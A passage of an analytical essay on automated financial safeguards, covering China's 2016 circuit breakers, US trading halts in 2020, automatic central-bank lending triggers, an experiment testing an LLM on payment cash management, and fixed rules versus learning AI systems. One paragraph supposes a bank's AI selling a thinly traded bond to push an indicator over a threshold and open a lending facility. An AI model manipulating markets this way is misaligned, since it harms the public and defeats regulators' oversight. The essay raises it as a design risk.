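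The design made the problem worse because, after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day. The 5% threshold was also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, noted that this threshold would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. The commission could have learned this from old price data before it introduced the rule, although the data could not have shown how traders would behave once they knew about the thresholds.

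### The American halts of March 2020

American markets pause for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index hit the 7% threshold four times in ten days but never reached 13%.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall that causes the first pause | 5% | 7% |
| Fall that closes the market for the day | 7% | 20% |
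| Further fall needed after the first pause | 2 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| Days with a pause | 2 | 4 |
| Days on which the rule closed the market early | 2 | 0 |

An American investor who missed the chance to sell before the first pause could expect another chance 15 minutes later, and so had less reason to panic. The two markets also had different investors and different bad news, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, but it suggests that small differences in a rule's numbers can matter a great deal.

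It does not show that the American halts helped. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working properly before the pauses and thinks it would probably have been fine without them. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Another theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, finds that a halt triggered by volatility would weaken the magnet effect.

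### Lending automatically before a run

Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to commit in advance to lending cash or securities when market indicators reach set levels. They might also lend to non-banks that are large in important markets. Borrowers would have to pledge collateral worth more than the loan, by a margin called a haircut.

China's experience is weaker evidence against this idea than it may appear. Investors hurry to sell before a trading halt because it will stop them from selling, whereas banks that expect cash from a lending facility should have less reason to run. But the magnet effect would return if the money could run out. If the central bank set aside €100 billion and banks expected to need €150 billion, each bank's AI would try to borrow first. The central bank could prevent this by giving each bank its own limit, based on the collateral that bank has already deposited.

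Timing is a harder problem. The Systemic Risk Centre article suggests releasing liquidity while private AI is still "contemplating whether to run". But market prices change only after somebody has started to sell, so a threshold based on prices would be crossed too late. A threshold low enough to be crossed at the first signs of trouble would also make the central bank lend on many days when no crisis was coming.

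Even a very accurate trigger would mostly produce false alarms. If a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, it has about one crisis per 10,750 trading days. A trigger that wrongly fires on one calm day in 1,000 would cause about 11 false alarms for every real crisis. The proposal therefore makes sense only if false alarms do little harm.

Central bank loans can cost the public little if the collateral is good. Suppose a bank pledges €10 billion of bonds, and a 10% haircut lets it borrow €9 billion. If there is no crisis, the bank repays the loan with interest and the public loses nothing. If the bank fails and the bonds lose 15% of their value, the central bank recovers €8.5 billion and loses €500 million. The central bank has to rely on the collateral because it cannot protect itself by lending only to banks that report enough capital. The failures after 2008 show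 how misleading those reports can be.

| Question | Capital triggers | China's circuit breaker | Automatic lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the trigger? | Congress sets the framework and regulators set most of the numbers | The securities regulator | The central bank, preferably within limits set by legislators |
| How could firms game it? | Recognise bad loans late | Sell before the market closes | Hold less cash, pledge weak assets or push the indicator over the threshold |
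| Who can stop it? | The bank's regulator and the FDIC can postpone closure, with written reasons | The regulator suspended it after four days | Danielsson and Uthemann do not say |
| Who pays for a false alarm? | Shareholders and dismissed managers | Investors who need to sell | The public, if a borrower fails and its collateral falls short |

A bank hides losses to avoid closure under a capital trigger, but it might exaggerate stress to set off a lending trigger and get a cheap loan. If that lending trigger depended on the price of a thinly traded bond, a bank's AI could discover that selling €200 million of it would open the facility to every bank. An hourly average of several prices would be harder to manipulate than one quote. Charging more than banks normally pay to borrow would also remove most of the reward for manipulation.

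A named official should be able to stop new loans, for instance if the facility opens because of faulty data. But banks that fear a sudden stop would borrow early, much as Chinese investors sold early. To discourage this, the central bank could promise to keep lending for a few hours after any decision to stop. Weak banks could use those hours to borrow more, which is another reason to set each bank's limit and collateral beforehand.

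### An AI agent managing payments

Danielsson and Uthemann's more ambitious facility would let the central bank's AI choose the intervention. An experiment by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of Canada provides some evidence on whether a general-purpose LLM can handle liquidity, though the task was an ordinary bank's, not a central bank's.

Banks send each other large payments through real-time gross settlement systems, which settle each payment individually and immediately. A cash manager has to keep enough money available for urgent payments without delaying others or holding costly idle cash. If a bank has €100 million and immediately pays the €70 million it owes, it has only €30 million left for an urgent €50 million payment that it may have to make within the hour.

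In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave ChatGPT's reasoning model simulated situations with sudden shortages and competing priorities. They tested whether it would keep a cash reserve, prioritize payments sensibly when money was tight, and balance speed against the use of cash. The model had no special training for the task, but its recommendations closely matched the main practices of prudent cash managers.

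In *Money Talks*, the Bank of Canada's version of their paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) suggested that LLMs could automate routine cash management. In a journal version, they wrote more cautiously of models that "assist" with the task, and called the scenarios stylised. The caution is justified because no real money moved. The test also rewarded agreement with established practice, which is a reasonable standard on a normal day but may be a poor one in a crisis.

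A prudent decision by one bank can harm others. If Bank A holds back €60 million to protect itself, Bank B may be unable to pay Bank C. An agent that manages one bank's cash well could therefore help cause a shortage if every bank used it. A better test of a central bank's AI would put 20 such agents in one simulated payment system, start a run, and compare the AI's interventions with a fixed lending rule. The test should include days when the agents are reacting only to a false rumour, because an AI that lends too readily would score very well if every day were a real crisis.

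### Fixed rules and learning systems

An authority can automate a decision with a fixed rule, an AI model that it tests and then freezes, or a system that keeps learning from new data.

| | Fixed rule | Frozen AI model | AI that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Anyone with the data can work out the result | Tests show what it usually does | Past tests may no longer apply |
| Adaptation | Slow, because somebody has to change the rule | Only when the authority approves a new version | Fast, but it may learn the wrong lesson |
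| Appeal | The firm can dispute the data or the rule's legality | An expert can rerun the case, but may not find the real reasons | An expert can do this only if the authority saved that day's version |
| Blame | Falls on those who wrote the rule or allowed an exception | Falls on whoever approved the model and its use | Harder to assign, because nobody approved the latest change |

Predictability matters most for emergency lending, because banks have a firmer reason to expect help under a published threshold than from a system that works out the best response at the time. This unpredictability is a serious weakness in the proposal for a central bank AI that chooses its own interventions. A secret trigger might be harder to game, but banks that cannot predict a rescue may run sooner.

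AI has the most to offer in adapting these rules. GAO and others have warned since the early 1990s that capital is a late indicator of a bank's problems, but the thresholds still depend on it. A learning system could start using a better indicator within weeks. But in good years it would have few bank failures to learn from, and it might classify a risky kind of lending as safe because it had not yet caused losses.

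In American law, appeal rights depend on how much judgement a decision involves. Regulators can treat a bank as if it were in a lower capital category because of bad management or unsafe practices, but they must first give it notice and the chance of a hearing. Between 2006 and early 2010, only one of the four regulators used this power, and only twice. If a regulator orders a bank to dismiss a director or executive, that person has ten days to ask for reinstatement and must show that staying would materially strengthen the bank. The agency must hold a hearing within 30 days and decide within another 60. An AI model's assessment of a bank's management involves at least as much judgement as an official's, so the bank should have the same right to a hearing before the assessment takes effect. A bank that needs cash within the hour cannot wait for a hearing, which is another reason for a lending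 facility to use simple criteria.

People can usually identify who is responsible for a fixed rule. In April 2026, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC lowered an optional capital threshold for smaller banks from 9% to 8%, the minimum that Congress allows (*Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). Banks that exceed the threshold count as well capitalised. If it proves too low, Congress knows whom to question. The law also requires an inspector general to review the supervision of any failed bank that costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, although this limit can rise temporarily when many banks fail. The Systemic Risk Centre article warns that when a private firm's AI causes damage, it may be impossible to tell whether the firm, its executives, the vendor or the developers are responsible. An authority can avoid some of that uncertainty by naming the official who approved each version of its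 AI system and requiring an independent review whenever the system causes a large loss.

An authority can also publish an AI model's instructions, objectives and test results, but these are a less exact guide to what will happen than the text of a rule. Anyone who reads "trading stops at 7%" knows what will happen at 6.9% and at 7.1%. A model that handles 1,000 test cases without an error could still have a true error rate as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to cases like those in the test, and the next crisis may not resemble them.

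The authority can get closer to a readable rule if AI proposes the numbers but doesn't apply them. A model could recalculate the threshold for a trading halt every quarter as volatility changes. A committee would examine the proposal, publish the new figure with its reasons and sign it before it took effect. Traders would know the threshold in advance, and a firm that thought it unreasonable could challenge the committee. The threshold might be out of date by the end of the quarter, so the committee would also need a quick way to change it.
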